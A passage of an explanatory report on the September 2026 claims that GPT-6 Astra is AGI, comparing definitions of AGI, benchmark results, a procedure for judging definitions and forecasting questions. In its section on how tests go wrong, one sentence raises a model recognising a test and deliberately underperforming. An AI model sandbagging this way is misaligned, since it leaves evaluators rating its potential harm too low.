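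Counting only the last games is a good design because early experiments don't lower a player's score. But the test used only one game, and mastering it can take a person dozens of attempts, so the experts and the models didn't have the same amount of practice. All three models are also older than Astra.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Brockman telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later say AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors weren't moved.

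Serious evidence supports the claim. OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's use of computers, since it can work through spreadsheets, forms and websites, often at superhuman speed. This emphasis is sensible, because a system that can operate any ordinary program could do a large part of office work.

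Within days OpenAI also published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, which Astra then formalized and verified. The result supports Brockman's remark about an "era" better than his suggestion about Astra.

Some people think the announcement came years late. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but already general. Forrester also concludes that AGI has arrived, at a barely competent level. It used a definition published 13 months earlier, which is better practice than choosing one after seeing the results.

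Critics first objected to the lack of a definition. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or a test. However, The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this phrase doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with what tools.

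OpenAI's charter has a more testable definition, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that this makes general intelligence depend on what labor markets happen to reward. OpenAI also didn't provide the evidence needed to show that Astra meets the definition. The GDPval result is missing. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, but neither score measures the share of economic work it can do, so they don't settle whether it can outperform people at most jobs.

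Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human mental ability. But it wouldn't refute a claim based on OpenAI's charter, which requires only most economically valuable work, because a system could fail at a trivial task and still meet that standard.

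Others thought that Astra lacked something essential. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and still learn much better. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and he thought it lacked a creative spark. A high score on practical work would not meet either standard, because Bach's is about learning efficiency and Goertzel's is about originality.

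The AGI Society noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. That doesn't mean Astra lacks them. Brockman's hedged statement is a defensible opinion about how people will look back on 2026. Huang's statement would need a definition before any test could confirm or refute it.

### The same claim under six positions

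Aguilera Briones had published a procedure for such disputes in June 2026. It rates a definition of AGI as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Competent people could agree on whether a system has passed.
- It requires breadth, and nobody can narrow the range of tasks after seeing the results.
- It is explicit about whether the system has to act autonomously.
- It specifies the standard, such as which people to compare the system with.
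- The threshold keeps the same meaning over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules.

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms educated adults on many mental tasks. The evidence used is from 2024 and 2025.

| What counts as the achievement | Example | Verdict |
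|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Popular claims that AI is better than people | Can pass, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human labor | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Place on a scale of levels | Google DeepMind's matrix | Not yet, because chatbots were only "Emerging" |
| Matching a person's range of abilities | Hendrycks's ten domains | Fails, especially on long-term memory |
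| Learning efficiently | Chollet's definition | Fails, with 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, since no single definition is possible | Critics of the term | No verdict |

The only definition that could certify the claim rated low on four of the five criteria, making it the weakest. It lets whoever makes the claim choose the tasks and the people for comparison. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge the claim until its supporters choose a definition, not that the claim is false. A supporter could reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things, since few employers care how a system's memory works. Aguilera Briones considers this argument legitimate but says that people should make it openly.

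One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the ratings, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent raters still need to try the procedure. The criteria also suit one purpose, settling public disputes. False alarms would be a defect there, but a rule meant to trigger safety measures early should accept some.

Astra's results have since removed the main reason for the failure on learning efficiency. Even so, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet, according to The Next Web. The verdict on long-term memory depends on whether notes count, which Astra's release did not settle.

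### How tests go wrong

Leaked questions can raise a score without raising ability. If a system has memorized the answers to 30% of a test's questions and can solve half of the rest, it will score 65% instead of 50%. Examiners can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and looking for a drop in the score. This check doesn't detect a system that has practiced thousands of similar questions, but such a system may have a real, though narrow, skill.

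Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game with instructions to play a character and failed without them, so a tester who left them out would have underestimated it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. An optimized score supports a claim about the product if customers get the same setup. But if experts spent weeks adjusting the prompts for one test, some of the ability belongs to the experts. On ARC-AGI-3, the higher score came mainly from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning.

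A model might also recognize a test and do badly on purpose. Examiners would then rate it too low, which is more dangerous than rating it too high when the levels measure potential harm.

Once the best systems score close to 100%, a test can no longer separate them. If 3% of the answers in its key are wrong, a perfect system will score about 97%, and a system that scores 99% has probably seen the key. Such a test also can't show that a system fails at the next level. Examiners need a harder test for that, and if they design it around what current systems can't do, every system will seem to be just short of the goal.

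Finally, the people who announce a result may have a stake in it. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and made the chips that trained Astra. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns.

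Critics also have a stake in the results. Marcus has a public bet against AI passing his ten tasks, and organizations that design tests benefit from demand for new ones. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they are a good reason to fix the definition and the pass mark before the test, and to have someone independent do the marking.

### Forecasting questions as tests

Forecasting sites have to fix a definition in advance, because forecasters won't bet on a question that nobody can settle. Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to do four things:

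- pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
- answer at least 90% of a set of Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, using only images of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

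The last criterion is a small learning test with a fixed budget. Prior training is a problem here too, because the internet has many guides to the game.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tasks as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the video game. But the question requires one system to do all four, and those are three different models. A later model could very likely do the first three, but someone has to show that it can.

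The stronger question, about "general" AI, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. The system must also do well on demanding tests of knowledge and programming and, given suitable robotic equipment, be able to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. A chatbot with no access to a robot therefore can't demonstrate that it qualifies, however good it is at mathematics.

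Both questions were still open in a Metaculus listing from mid-2026, apparently from before Astra's release.

| Question | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | November 8, 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Forecasts for weakly general AI have moved both later and earlier. An older version of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of December 11, 2026. Metaculus forecasters later moved it to June 2028, and then to September 2027. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market with the stronger question's criteria, gave an expected date in 2036. That date is an average, so a few very late dates pull it well beyond the median.

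Definitions can change forecasts by even more than that. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, although the two may sound like the same achievement.

Fixed criteria also become outdated. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, so Metaculus's administrators have had to interpret what passing it would require. And a system can meet a criterion long before the question resolves, because someone has to run the test and publish the result. The date on which the question about weakly general AI resolves may depend on when someone tests a leading model on a video game from 1984.
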